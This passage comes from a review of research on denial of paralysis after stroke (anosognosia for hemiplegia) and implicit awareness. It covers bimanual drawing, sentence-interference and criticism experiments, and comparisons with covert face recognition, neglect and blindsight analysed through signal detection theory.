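| *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* | 29 | 7 | Using the right hand to bring the left hand and the examiner's hand together |
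| Moro and colleagues (MUNA) | 48 | 14 | A prompt one-handed method in all three tasks |

Together, these come to 26 of 91 deniers, or 29%. The criteria differ too much for this to be a proper estimate, but it is reasonable to think that roughly a quarter to a third of deniers take account of their paralysis when they act.

### Judging tasks instead of doing them

*Unawareness for motor impairment and distorted perception of task difficulty*, by Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala, describes the Errand Choice Test, a modern descendant of Ramachandran's choice test. Patients see drawings of two everyday tasks, one needing one hand and the other needing two, such as combing one's hair and folding a sheet in half. They say which would be easier for them in their current condition. They judge 16 such pairs and are offered no prizes. Two more pairs, in which one task is clearly harder for anyone,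 check that patients are paying attention.

The scoring is based on the answers of healthy volunteers, who answered every question twice, once as themselves and once imagining that they could not move one arm. If the share of volunteers who picked the one-handed task was 25 percentage points higher when they imagined paralysis, a patient who picks that task scores 25 points. Pairs therefore count for more when the choice depends more on having two working hands. The maximum total is 405, and a score below 318 indicates unawareness.

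Patients who scored above the cut-off averaged 387.1, while those below it averaged 235.8, almost the same as the 241.0 that healthy volunteers scored when they answered as themselves. Cocchini and colleagues conclude that the unaware patients judged the tasks as if they had two good hands. This is plausible, but the comparison is partly circular. The test's own cut-off defined who was unaware, so that group's average had to be low. But it didn't have to be so close to the healthy average, which suggests that the patients understood the tasks and weren't answering at random.

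Seventy-one patients had valid results on both the Errand Choice Test and the VATAm. Of the 33 who were unaware on the VATAm, 18 were also unaware on the Errand Choice Test, but 15 were not. Those 15 overrated their ability to do two-handed tasks, yet correctly picked one-handed tasks as easier. Four other patients were unaware on the Errand Choice Test but not on the VATAm.

This seems to conflict with Ramachandran's 17 choices out of 18, but differences between the tests could explain it. His patients stood to win more for the two-handed task, which gave them a reason to attempt it even if they had doubts. The patients in the newer study also varied more. Thirty of the 73 recruited could still move the affected arm to some extent, and some were only mildly unaware on the VATAm. A patient with a weak arm may think both "I can still fold a sheet" and "combing my hair would be easier" without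 contradiction. The newer test also still relies on what patients say. Its questions are about the tasks, whereas the VATAm's are about the patient's abilities, so the 15 patients may only show that explicit awareness depends on the question. Marcel and colleagues' questions about the examiner have the same problem.

### Drawing circles with a paralysed hand

When people draw straight lines with one hand while drawing circles with the other, the lines start to bulge, because the plan for one hand interferes with the movement of the other. In *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues used this interference to test whether deniers were trying to move the paralysed hand or only saying that they had moved it.

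The researchers tested three patients who denied their paralysis, five who knew about it, two patients with motor neglect and ten healthy people. Patients with motor neglect are not paralysed but fail to use one side of the body unless someone urges them to. Everyone wore a blindfold and drew vertical lines with the right hand. In one condition they did only this. In the other two, they were also asked either to draw circles with the left hand or to imagine doing so. A tablet recorded the right hand, and the researchers calculated how far its path strayed from a vertical line.

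When asked to draw with both hands, the three deniers drew lines that bulged about as much as those of healthy people, although their left hands did not move. The effect was statistically significant in each denier. It was absent in patients who knew they were paralysed and in those with motor neglect. Afterwards, the deniers rated the left hand's drawing at 3 or 4 out of 4, while the examiner rated it at 0.

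Imagining the circles did not produce a significant bulge in any group. Beccherle and colleagues attribute the effect to imagining the movement, but this finding doesn't fit that explanation. The deniers were evidently doing more than picturing a circle. Garbarini and Pia (2013), in *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors*, argue that because the impaired hand doesn't move, any effect on the healthy hand must come from an ongoing motor programme for the impaired one.

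One of the deniers, CI, had also lost all feeling in the left arm and any sense of its position, yet CI's lines still bulged. So the brain can apparently prepare a movement for a hand from which it receives almost no information. Garbarini and colleagues believe that patients feel they have moved because this plan is intact and the brain doesn't detect the mismatch between the plan and the motionless hand, as in the theory of Berti and colleagues.

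This is strong evidence that denial affects how patients move as well as what they say. The healthy hand behaves as it would if the patient's false belief were true, and it is hard to see how a patient could fake that. It also counts against the idea that deniers know about the paralysis as other patients do and merely refuse to say so, because the patients who knew about it did not show the effect. Those patients may not have tried to draw the circles, though, since they had been paralysed for 25 to 60 days, which is long enough to have given up trying.

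But the bulging lines do not prove that a patient has no knowledge of the paralysis. Garbarini and colleagues mention an experiment by Franz and Ramachandran (1998) on amputees who vividly felt that they could move a phantom hand. Their lines also bulged, although they knew the hand was gone. Apparently a person can plan to move a hand while knowing that it will not move.

All three deniers in the drawing experiment also approached everyday two-handed tasks as if both hands worked, so they belonged to the majority who show no sign of implicit knowledge. Garbarini and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with a larger group that includes deniers who do compensate. If these compensating patients drew straight lines, they would probably have stopped planning movements for the paralysed hand, even if they still denied the paralysis. If their lines bulged, they would be planning such movements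 while also allowing for the paralysis.

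## Slowed responses, emotion and bodily reactions to the deficit

Some knowledge of the paralysis could affect a patient without guiding any movement of the good hand. Researchers can look for such knowledge by timing patients on a task unrelated to the arm and checking whether they slow down when disability comes up.

The idea comes from research on anxiety. People who are afraid of spiders take longer to name the colour of the ink when the printed word is "web" than when it is "chair". They don't need to read the word to do the task, but its meaning matters to them and takes up some of their attention. Psychologists call the delay "interference". It can reveal a concern that someone would deny, because researchers don't have to ask about it.

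However, interference shows only that a subject matters to someone. Disability may matter to a stroke patient because their brain has registered that the arm is paralysed, but also because they find any talk of illness frightening or are tired of arguing with doctors about the arm. A useful experiment should therefore compare responses to disability with responses to other upsetting subjects, and compare patients who deny their paralysis with equally paralysed patients who are aware of it.

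### Distracting words

Nardone, Ward and colleagues (2007), in *Attention and emotion in anosognosia*, measured how quickly people responded to a target while distracting words appeared, some associated with the effects of hemiplegia. When a hemiplegia-related word appeared, people without anosognosia responded faster, as the researchers had expected, but deniers responded more slowly. Esposito, Palermo and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Selective Attention*, add that neutral words did not slow the deniers, so they were not just easier to distract.

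Nardone and colleagues take the slowing as evidence of implicit awareness, and compare it to what earlier researchers had described as repression, the keeping of painful thoughts out of consciousness. They also think the words slowed patients because of recently learned associations. A word that became upsetting only after the stroke must owe its effect to something the patient has learned since then.

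What puzzles me about this kind of result, a sceptic might say, is its direction.

People who openly acknowledge their paralysis sped up, but they should have slowed down the most if slowing measured knowledge of the paralysis. Knowledge must therefore slow people only when it conflicts with what they believe or want to believe. That is plausible, but then the delay measures a conflict about disability, and knowledge of the paralysis is only one possible source of that conflict.

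The interpretation also depends on who was in the comparison group, which the two papers describe differently. Esposito and colleagues call them healthy, in which case the stroke itself might explain the difference between the groups. Nardone and colleagues call them non-anosognosic, which normally means patients who have the deficit and acknowledge it.

### Sentences that need the wrong ending

Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, added a comparison with other upsetting subjects. They tested 14 patients with right-hemisphere strokes and left-sided paralysis, seven of whom denied the paralysis. The patients had to complete each sentence with an unrelated word. In a standard test of this kind, one sentence begins "London is a very busy", and the patient has to hold back the automatic answer, "city", and say something like "banana".

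*Paralysis deniers have subconscious insight into their disability* (2010), a short account of the experiment, reports that the neutral sentences were about cars, the negative ones about violence, and the rest about stroke and physical disability. On a different occasion, patients also rated how relevant the same sentences were to themselves, according to King's College London's *Unconscious interference without conscious re-representation* (2010).

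Suppose a patient takes an average of 4 seconds to answer the neutral sentences about cars, 4.5 seconds for those about violence and 6 seconds for those about disability. Violence slows this patient by half a second and disability by two seconds, so disability has an extra effect of 1.5 seconds. Subtracting the time for neutral sentences corrects for patients who are slow at everything, and subtracting the effect of violence corrects for unpleasant subjects slowing people down in general.

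The extra effect of disability was significantly larger in deniers than in patients who knew they were paralysed. Yet the deniers rated the disability sentences as less relevant to themselves than the other patients did. When Fotopoulou and colleagues analysed the deniers individually, six of the seven differed significantly from the comparison group in this way.

That is a much higher proportion than the quarter to a third of deniers who take account of their paralysis when they act. With only seven patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%, but even 40% is above that range. Perhaps information about the paralysis can slow an answer in many patients but is available for planning a movement in only a few. Alternatively, the sentence task may measure something besides knowledge of the paralysis.

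### Whether slowing shows knowledge of one's own paralysis

The comparison with violence makes it unlikely that the deniers were slow just because the disability sentences were unpleasant. The comparison with aware patients helps rule out the possibility that anyone in hospital after a stroke will be sensitive about disability. The aware patients were also paralysed by strokes, but the disability sentences slowed them less.

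However, the two groups differed in more than their beliefs. Patients who accept that they are paralysed may talk about it every day with nurses and therapists, and could have got used to the subject. Deniers may still find paralysis threatening without knowing that they have it.

Patients who deny their paralysis also know that other people think they are paralysed, because doctors repeatedly ask them to lift the arm and then tell them that it did not move. Someone falsely accused of theft would probably respond slowly to sentences about stealing, and might well rate them as irrelevant, but this wouldn't show that they secretly knew they were a thief. The same objection applies to the recent associations that Nardone and colleagues describe, because a patient could have learned them from these exchanges with doctors.

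It would help to include sentences about frightening illnesses the patients did not have, such as cancer or blindness. If deniers were equally slow on those, they would probably be reacting to illness in general. It would help even more to include another claim that staff kept repeating and the deniers disputed, such as that they were not ready to go home. If deniers were slow only on sentences about paralysis, the case for implicit knowledge would be much stronger.

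The gap between the two sessions is a smaller problem. Denial fluctuates, but awareness is unlikely to have changed in the same direction in six of the seven patients by chance.

Disability therefore very likely had some special significance for most of these patients that they didn't acknowledge. It is less certain that this was because they knew about their own arm. In the account by King's College London, Fotopoulou goes further and says that the findings bear on how people can have experiences "selectively, purposefully, yet unconsciously forgotten". A delay in answering can show that information is having an effect, but not that the patient forgot anything on purpose.

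### Where the damage was

Fotopoulou and colleagues also compared the brain lesions of the deniers and the aware patients. The main difference was that the deniers' damage included the front of the insula, a region of cortex folded deep inside the brain. Their damage also extended to lower motor areas, the basal ganglia, the deep white matter, and limbic structures, which are involved in emotion and memory.

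One explanation of denial uses an idea that Craig (2009), in *The anterior insula and human awareness*, proposes as a possible basis for all subjective feelings. On this view, the brain first represents signals from the body in a basic form, and the front of the insula then represents them again in a form that a person can feel. If a stroke damages this second stage, information about the paralysis could still reach the brain and slow the patient's answers, but the patient would never feel that the paralysis was theirs.

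This would explain the results without supposing that patients are hiding anything from themselves. But *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) describes a patient whose self-awareness survived extensive damage to the insula on both sides and to two other regions thought to be essential for it. So the insula can't be necessary for self-awareness in general, though it could still be necessary for the narrower ability to notice a sudden change in one's own body.

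The lesion findings are also more informative about denial than about implicit awareness. Nearly all the deniers showed signs of implicit awareness, so comparing them with the aware patients can't reveal which damage destroys it. The only evidence on that comes from the one denier who did not show the effect, who had more damage to the cortex, mostly in frontal areas but also in the parietal and occipital lobes, towards the back of the brain. Moro and colleagues, by contrast, had linked weak implicit awareness in their lifting task partly to white matter damage near the basal ganglia. The tasks were different, and one patient could be an exception for many reasons, including an unreliable measurement.

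### Emotion about other things

Many deniers seem strangely calm, though often only about their paralysis. Babinski called indifference to a paralysis anosodiaphoria, and it can occur with or without denial. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou note that deniers have a normal range of emotions but direct them at other things. Some become far too exasperated by small disappointments, and a few express hatred of the paralysed limb.

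*The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, by Besharati and colleagues, mentions similar observations from psychotherapy. When therapists talked about loss with patients who denied their deficit, some briefly acknowledged the paralysis and became depressed, particularly when the loss seemed unrelated to their disability.

Weeping over a cold lunch is weak evidence that a patient is grieving for the arm, because people who have just had a stroke have plenty of other reasons to be upset, and a stroke can itself make people cry or lose their temper more easily. A therapist who expects to find misplaced grief will also tend to notice it. The outbursts would be better evidence if deniers had more of them than equally disabled patients who knew about their paralysis, or if they had them mainly after failing to move the arm. The brief admissions in therapy are more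 interesting, but like the admissions after cold water, they may have happened because denial also lifts by itself.

These observations count against the theory, discussed by Turnbull (2008), that the right hemisphere is specialised for negative emotions and that patients with damage there deny their paralysis because they can no longer feel bad about it. Deniers tend to report less depression and anxiety on questionnaires, but that could be a result of denial, since people who think they are well have less reason to be depressed.

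A more informative test is to evoke an emotion and see whether the patient feels it. In affective story recall, people recount events from their own lives that made them sad, happy, afraid or angry, then rate how strongly they feel each emotion. Someone who had lost the capacity for sadness should be able to tell the sad story without feeling sad. Besharati and colleagues cite work by Turnbull, Evans and Owen (2005) and by Vocat and colleagues in which patients who denied their paralysis were as able as comparison groups to experience negative emotions. A general loss of negative emotion is therefore unlikely to cause denial. These findings suggest that such patients could be upset by their paralysis, but they don't show that the patients know about it.

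### Denial as self-protection

If patients can feel distress and also register their paralysis, they may be denying the paralysis to protect themselves. *Anosognosia as motivated unawareness*, a review of the evidence on emotion, concludes that psychological defence is part of the explanation. It bases this on signs of implicit awareness, fluctuations in awareness, and the dramatic effects psychotherapy can have on awareness.

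Two findings give good reason to doubt that defence is the main cause of denial. Beccherle and colleagues report that some patients admit their leg is paralysed but deny that their arm is, while the opposite is rare. Defence does not easily explain why patients would need protection from knowing about one limb but not the other. A defence should also depend on the patient's personality, but *The ABCs of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Caronna, 2011) reports that Vocat and colleagues found no link between denial and personality or emotional traits.

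Patients often become more depressed as denial fades. This could be because denial had been protecting them, or because they have only just found out that they are paralysed.

### Criticism and praise

In an experiment on the role of emotion, Besharati and colleagues compared eight patients who denied their paralysis with eight who knew they were paralysed. They later dropped one of the aware patients from the main analysis because of an extreme score. To make the patients feel good or bad about themselves without mentioning the arm, they used the sentence-completion test that the "London" example comes from.

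In the first part, patients completed sentences in the obvious way, and the examiner praised them with remarks such as "Excellent work". After a half-hour break, the patients had to give unrelated words instead, which is much harder, and the examiner told them things like "You are doing poorly so far". The criticism was believable because both groups made an abnormal number of errors.

Before and after each part, patients answered seven questions about their ability to move. For some questions, they also had to attempt the action, such as waving with the left hand, and then say whether they had done it. Each answer scored 0 for awareness, 0.5 for partial awareness and 1 for unawareness, so the total could range from 0 to 7. Besharati and colleagues used four versions of the questions so that patients could not just learn the right answers.

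After criticism, the deniers' scores improved by an average of 2.55 points, while the aware patients' scores improved by less than one point. Neither group improved after praise. Before the criticism, one woman insisted that she could move her arm, "no problem". Afterwards she said, "I don't think I can move this arm now, it feels weak". She was also no longer sure that she could tie a knot, and when she tried, she admitted that she couldn't.

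The difference between the groups is weaker evidence than the difference between praise and criticism within the deniers, because patients who already know that they are paralysed score close to zero and have almost no room to improve. The deniers answered the same kinds of questions and attempted the same kinds of actions in both conditions, so neither the questions nor the failed attempts can explain why they improved in only one. In the cold-water cases, by contrast, the examination itself could have lifted the denial.

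Criticism always came second in the main experiment, so patients might have improved because they had already been asked about their arm several times. Besharati and colleagues therefore tested two more patients who denied their deficit, this time with the criticism first. These patients' scores improved by 5 and 3.5 points after the criticism, so the order is unlikely to explain the improvement.

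But reversing the order did not separate the criticism from the difficulty of the test, because the examiner always criticised patients on the hard part and praised them on the easy part. Struggling to find unrelated words might have made patients more alert or more doubtful of their abilities even without any feedback. Praising some patients on the hard part and criticising others on it would have settled this.

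The patients felt worse after the criticism. On a scale from 0 (very unhappy) to 5 (very happy), their ratings averaged 3.83 after praise and 2.17 after criticism. The drop was similar in deniers and aware patients, which is further evidence that deniers can feel bad when something goes wrong.

### What the criticism may have changed

The criticism might have broken down the deniers' resistance to admitting a paralysis they had known about all along. Or it might have made them more willing to believe bad news about themselves, so that they drew the right conclusion from evidence they had previously dismissed. For example, people who have just failed a test may more readily accept that they have also failed to wave.

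They might also have become gloomier about everything, in which case some of their admissions would be correct only by luck. Besharati and colleagues checked for this by asking three other patients about their drawings, which neglect can distort. The only denier among them became no more aware of the faults in her drawing after criticism. One of the aware patients became somewhat more aware of such faults after criticism, but much more so after praise. This suggests that criticism does not make people harsher about themselves in general, though three patients are too few to be sure.

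The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that denial is self-protection. If patients deny the paralysis to avoid feeling bad, making them feel bad should give them more reason to deny it. A supporter of the theory could reply that the criticism overwhelmed the psychological defence, but a theory that can explain both more and less denial after criticism isn't of much use here.

Besharati and colleagues prefer an explanation that combines emotion with brain damage. They propose that damage to the insula and basal ganglia weakens the signals that normally tell patients about their bodies and motivate them to revise their beliefs, so patients go on believing what was true before the stroke. Criticism from other people can supply some of the missing negative feeling. In line with this, deniers improved less after criticism if they had damage to the front of the insula, nearby white matter,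 or the putamen (part of the basal ganglia).

The improvement was temporary. When Besharati and colleagues reassessed the patients one to three days later, their awareness did not differ significantly from its level before the experiment. Fear does not seem to work the same way as criticism, since patients who were aware of their deficit also lowered their ratings in response to the dangerous actions that D'Imperio and colleagues used.

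### Reacting to failure in Alzheimer's disease

People with Alzheimer's disease often overestimate how well they have done on a test, so researchers can study whether they react emotionally to failures they don't report. Mograbi and colleagues (2012) gave patients and healthy people of similar age computer tasks designed to make them succeed or fail. The patients misjudged their performance more than the healthy people did. But failure, compared with success, affected the patients' facial expressions and reported feelings about as much as it affected those of the healthy people.

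This is a more direct test than watching for tears on the ward, because the researchers controlled when the failures happened. It suggests that a failure can affect someone's mood without leading them to judge their performance accurately. But patients with Alzheimer's disease have poor memories, and a bad mood can outlast the memory of what caused it. They may have been explicitly aware of each mistake when they made it, but forgotten most of them by the time they had to judge their performance.

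Deniers of hemiplegia are less likely to have this problem, since many of them deny the arm's failure to move within seconds of trying to move it. A similar experiment with them would therefore be easier to interpret. It would need to compare their reactions to failed movements of the left hand and to equally obvious failures unrelated to the paralysis.

### Skin conductance

People can partly control their facial expressions and how they rate their mood, but they have much less control over sweating. When people are aroused, their sweat glands become more active and their skin conducts electricity better, which researchers can measure with electrodes on the fingers. Researchers have used this method to look for hidden recognition in people who cannot consciously recognise faces. It would be an obvious way to test whether patients who deny their paralysis react to it.

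Very little evidence of this kind exists. The closest recordings come from research on whether patients feel that a limb belongs to them, and even those measured reactions to pain or the threat of it. Neither skin conductance nor heart rate is yet a standard measure of implicit awareness in patients who deny their deficits.

Romano, Gandola and colleagues (2014), in *Arousal responses to noxious stimuli in somatoparaphrenia*, studied patients with the delusion that one of their limbs belongs to someone else. These patients had a weaker skin response than normal when something painful approached the disowned limb. Patients who had impaired awareness of sensation but still felt that the limb was theirs reacted normally. So the body can prepare for a threat to a limb even when the patient's awareness of feeling in it is impaired. But people pull away from a needle whether or not they think the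 arm works, so a normal reaction to a threat is no evidence that the patient has registered a paralysis.

Such recordings need careful interpretation because bodily responses can also match a false belief. Garbarini, Fossataro and colleagues (2014), in *Embodiment of others' hands elicits arousal responses similar to the own hands*, tested patients with the opposite delusion, who claimed that the examiner's hand was their own. When the examiner's hand received a painful stimulus, the patients' skin responded much as it would have for their own hands.

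Deniers might show the same thing. If their skin response to a failed movement were no different from their response to a successful one, their bodies would be reacting in line with the denial, as their good hands do when they try to draw with both. If they responded more strongly to the failure while insisting that the arm had moved, that would be some of the best evidence for implicit awareness. Researchers would still need to rule out that patients were just trying harder with the left arm, since effort also makes people sweat. They could compare this response with the one patients show when pushing with the right hand against something that won't move.

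## Covert knowledge in face blindness, neglect and blindsight

The idea that people might know about their paralysis without being able to say so draws heavily on work on three other disorders. Patients with face blindness, neglect or blindsight can react to faces, pictures or lights that they say they don't recognise or can't see. Neuropsychologists call this covert knowledge, and Schacter based a model of awareness on such cases.

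### Faces that patients cannot recognise

People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, cannot recognise familiar people by their faces, though they may still know them by voice or name. The condition can follow damage to the occipital and temporal lobes. *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia* (Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton, 2024) reviews evidence from the 1980s that some of these patients recognise faces covertly. Bauer (1984) and Tranel and Damasio (1985) measured patients' skin conductance while they looked at faces. The responses differed between familiar and unfamiliar faces, although the patients did not consciously recognise the familiar ones.

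A skin response shows that the brain has distinguished familiar faces from strangers' faces, but not that it has identified anyone. Learning tasks provide better evidence of identification. When researchers asked patients to memorise which name went with which face, the patients learned true pairs faster than false ones, so they must have had some information about whose face each one was, unless the true names suited the faces better, for instance in age or sex.

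De Haan, Young and Newcombe (1987) looked for interference instead. In tasks of this kind, patients sort printed names into categories such as politicians and pop stars while ignoring a face shown with each name. If a patient takes longer to classify "Paul McCartney" next to Margaret Thatcher's face than next to another pop star's, the patient must have picked up something about Thatcher's occupation from her face. The faces affected patients' reaction times even though the patients could not say whose faces they were.

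The experiments that timed patients who deny their paralysis used the same logic, but distress is a much less likely explanation in face blindness. It's hard to see why a politician's face would upset a patient only when it appears next to a singer's name.

Not all patients with face blindness show covert recognition. Newcombe, Young and de Haan described a patient in 1989 who showed no sign of it. One explanation for the difference is that patients with covert recognition have an intact face recognition system that the injury has cut off from awareness. Another is that the system is damaged in all patients, but in some it still works well enough to affect reaction times.

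The strongest evidence for partial damage comes from patients who briefly recovered conscious recognition. Pitcher and colleagues describe PV, whom Sergent and Poncet showed eight faces at once, none of which she could name. When the researchers told her that all eight people had the same profession, she said they were politicians, named seven and gave biographical details of the eighth. She said these were the first faces she had recognised in 15 years. The same hint worked for eight actors, but not for singers or television personalities. When she later saw the faces one at a time, she recognised none of them.

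If PV's recognition system had been intact but disconnected, a hint about professions should not have reconnected it. But if its signals were too weak, the hint could have strengthened some of them enough for recognition.

Pitcher and colleagues tested whether seeing several photographs of a person together would help Herschel, a 66-year-old man who had become face-blind after two strokes. They showed him photographs one at a time, six each of ten famous people and ten strangers, and asked whether he recognised them. After a short rest, he saw the six photographs of each person together. He had not recognised six of the famous people from any single photograph, but he identified three of those six when he saw their photographs together: King Charles, Paul McCartney and Priti Patel. Five weeks later, he again recognised McCartney only when he saw the photographs together.

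A second look at the photographs is unlikely to explain this. The later session ended with another round of single photographs, in which Herschel recognised nine out of 60, compared with 11 in the first round. He never claimed to recognise a stranger, so he had not simply become more willing to guess. However, the researchers told him that each group showed only one person, which may have helped as much as seeing several views at once.

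The experiment did not measure covert recognition, but it suggests that covert recognition is more likely to be a faint version of ordinary recognition than a separate store of hidden knowledge. A patient whose recognition is very faint might have a vague conscious sense of familiarity and still say "no" when asked about it.

### The burning house

The best-known example of covert knowledge is probably from neglect. Marshall and Halligan (1988) showed a woman with left-sided neglect two drawings of a house, identical except that flames were coming from the left side of one. She said the houses were the same, but when asked which she would prefer to live in, she consistently chose the one that was not on fire.

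Her preference for the safe house may not mean that some part of her understood that the other was burning. When Bisiach and Rusconi (1990) repeated the experiment with other patients, some consistently preferred the burning house. A consistent preference for either house shows that a patient's brain has registered a difference between the drawings. Only a preference for the safe house suggests that it has registered what the difference means, and even then the patient may just dislike clutter.

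Moore, Hobden and colleagues (2025), in *Burning houses revisited*, tested this with 54 stroke survivors, 21 of whom had neglect. The patients saw pairs of pictures on a computer, said whether they were the same, and then said which they preferred. In the important pairs, one picture was normal and the other had either fire or plain shading added on one side. If patients were responding to danger, they should have avoided the fire more than the shading.

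In the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, only one patient reliably preferred the normal pictures while saying the two pictures were identical, and that patient did not have neglect. With looser criteria, the researchers found five more such patients, one of whom had signs of neglect. All six avoided the shaded pictures about as much as the burning ones.

The effect is therefore rare, and the meaning of the fire probably does not cause it. The true rate may be even lower than six in 54, because when dozens of patients are tested individually, some may show a reliable-looking preference by chance, especially under looser criteria. Marshall and Halligan's patient may still have been responding to the fire, but her choices can no longer be taken as typical of people with neglect.

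There is better evidence that patients can process the meaning of pictures they neglect. Berti and Rizzolatti (1992) asked patients with neglect to decide whether a picture on the right showed an animal or a fruit, while another picture appeared on the left. The patients answered faster when both pictures came from the same category, although they denied seeing the one on the left. This is called priming, where one stimulus speeds up the response to a related one. It also occurred when the pictures showed two different animals or two different fruits, so a match in shape does not explain it.

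Esposito and colleagues cite several other studies in which patients responded to the meaning of neglected stimuli, so this conclusion does not depend on one experiment. However, all such experiments rely on patients' reports that they did not see the picture on the left. A patient who glimpsed it but was not confident enough to say so could produce the same reaction times.

### Guessing in a blind field

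The same doubt has led to a long dispute about blindsight, in which people respond to things in a part of their visual field where they say they see nothing. Blindsight follows damage to the primary visual cortex, where most visual information enters the cortex. Signals from the eyes can also travel through the midbrain. Esposito and colleagues note that disrupting this route in monkeys with this kind of damage impairs their remaining vision.

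Weiskrantz and colleagues reported the classic experiments in 1974. Their patient, DB, had damage on the right side of the brain and said he saw nothing in the left half of his field of view. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes how they first flashed a light in the blind area and asked DB to move his eyes to where he guessed it had been. His eye movements matched the light's position only weakly. When they then asked him to reach for the position with a finger, he was much more accurate, especially when the target was large.

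Next they made DB choose between two answers, such as X or O, or a horizontal or vertical line, even though he said he saw nothing. His accuracy was well above chance and improved with larger stimuli. This procedure, called forced choice, can uncover information that a patient would never volunteer, because "I don't know" isn't one of the answers.

In such cases, small islands of visual cortex may survive the injury and produce some ordinary vision, as Phillips (2021) notes in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*. This is hard to rule out for DB, because the metal clips in his brain prevented careful mapping of his injury. The evidence is better for GY, the most studied patient, who lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex on the left side after a traffic accident at age eight. Under some conditions, he could tell almost perfectly which way something was moving in his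 blind field.

Some patients seem to use such information without being prompted to guess. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the evidence, describes a patient who walked around obstacles in a room, which is closer to everyday use of information than guessing between X and O. The case doesn't establish whether the patient had no experience of the obstacles or only a very poor one.

### How caution can produce denial

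Signal detection theory can explain how people deny seeing things that they detect. In this theory, a yes-or-no answer depends on the strength of an internal signal and on a response criterion, which is how strong the signal has to be before the person says "yes". Phillips and Block, in a debate about unconscious perception, illustrate this with a person who could adopt either a fairly liberal criterion or a very conservative one.

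Suppose a researcher sometimes shows a person a faint flash of light and sometimes shows nothing. The person's sensory signal varies, even when nothing is shown. It averages 0 when there is no light and 1 when there is, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The person's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which here is 1.

A person with a neutral criterion says "yes" whenever the signal is above 0.5, halfway between the averages. A cautious person says "yes" only when it is above 2.5. Assuming that the signals follow a normal distribution, their answers would be:

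| Criterion | "Yes" when there is a light | "Yes" when there is none | Correct in forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (0.5) | 69% | 31% | 76% |
| Cautious (2.5) | 7% | Under 1% | 76% |

In the forced-choice version, the light appears in one of two periods, and the person has to say which. Both people pick the period with the stronger signal, so their criteria don't matter. The signal averages 1 higher in the period with the light, and the difference has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, so they choose correctly 76% of the time. This figure is also the signal's AUROC, since each forced choice compares a light with a blank.

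The cautious person denies 93% of the lights but does as well as the neutral person when forced to choose. If every signal comes with an experience of matching strength, the two people have the same experiences. They differ only in how strong an experience has to be before they say they saw a light. A cautious criterion can therefore make someone deny almost every light without any loss of awareness.

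But the table would be the same if signals below 2.5 produced no experience at all. The cautious person's report of seeing nothing would then be true. Signal detection theory explains how someone can deny seeing anything and still guess well, but it doesn't establish which signals are conscious.

The burning-house task has the same structure. Someone who is unsure whether two houses are the same may cautiously answer "yes", but someone asked which house is nicer has to choose one. Phillips's earlier paper *Consciousness and Criterion* argues that this problem affects every study of unconscious seeing in neglect that relies on patients' reports.

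### Whether blindsight is faint conscious vision

Phillips thinks that people with blindsight, like the cautious person in the example, have conscious experiences in the blind field but are reluctant to call them seeing because they are so faint and so unlike normal vision. He points out that Azzopardi and Cowey (1998) measured GY's criterion as about 2 when GY had to say yes or no, and about 0 in forced choice. These figures are distances from the neutral point, so GY was about as cautious in the yes-or-no task as the person in the example.

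A patient's report of awareness can also depend on how the question is worded. Stoerig and Barth (2001) asked GY to press a button when he saw a bright patch, and he hardly ever pressed it for patches in the blind field. When they asked him to press it when he was *aware* of something, he responded to the same patches in large parts of that field. In another experiment, GY knew where to expect a flashing black circle. At two positions in his blind field, he was right on 98% and 97% of trials, reported awareness on 65% and 62%, and said he was "seeing a lot".

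These results make it hard to maintain that GY never had any visual experience in his blind field. Michel and Lau (2021), in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that patients are aware of some stimuli, but they object that awareness of *something* cannot explain how a patient tells an X from an O. To tell them apart by conscious vision, the patient would need to experience the shape. They suggest that patients may learn to notice side effects of a stimulus, such as their own eye movements, and so know that something appeared without seeing what it was.

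Studies of other patients have not settled the matter. *Seeing without Seeing?* (Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues, 2008) reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in a patient called GR, but a further experiment that used a different way of reporting awareness suggested that GR did not have unconscious vision.

Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested a patient called SL, and Phillips cites their results to support his view. But Michel and Lau point out that SL performed at chance in four of the five tasks, yet reported awareness more than half the time. Her awareness cannot have helped her much in those tasks. This weakens the case for treating reports of awareness as a sign of the vision that produces correct guesses, but one patient cannot show that the two are unrelated in everyone.

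#### Equal performance, unequal awareness

Michel and Lau's best evidence comes from Persaud and colleagues (2011), who weakened the stimuli on GY's good side until he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side but only 3% on the blind side.

GY was equally willing to bet on his answers on both sides, but his bets on the blind side were a poorer guide to whether a particular answer was right. He apparently knew that he was doing well overall but couldn't tell which answers were right. Michel and Lau think that he could have learned to tell over the years if his experiences on the blind side had merely been unfamiliar.

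Phillips replies that people can perform equally well from very different experiences. A colour-blind driver can tell from the position of a traffic light whether to stop, and someone who can't perceive shapes can tell from its colour. GY might have had an odd experience on the blind side that was good enough for the task but did not seem like seeing. He could then have used a stricter criterion on that side.

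This is possible, but hard to test unless Phillips can say what the odd experience was like. Michel and Lau also cite evidence that healthy people find it difficult to use different criteria for different places in the visual field. But GY, unlike healthy people in an experiment, had spent decades with one good side and one blind one.

#### Where the criterion is set

Much of the disagreement is about what a criterion is. Phillips treats it as a rule for answering questions. Michel and Lau think there is also a perceptual criterion, a level of activity in the visual system below which a person experiences nothing. Brain cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, but people don't constantly have faint experiences of elephants. If GY's perceptual criterion is too high, he may be reporting his experience correctly when he says he sees nothing.

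They cite illusions that show up as changes of criterion even though they clearly affect what people see. In one, two moving objects can appear to pass through each other or to bounce apart, and a sound can change which one people see. In mice, researchers have shifted the criterion by altering the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex. They did this unpredictably from one presentation to the next, probably too quickly for the animals to change their strategy.

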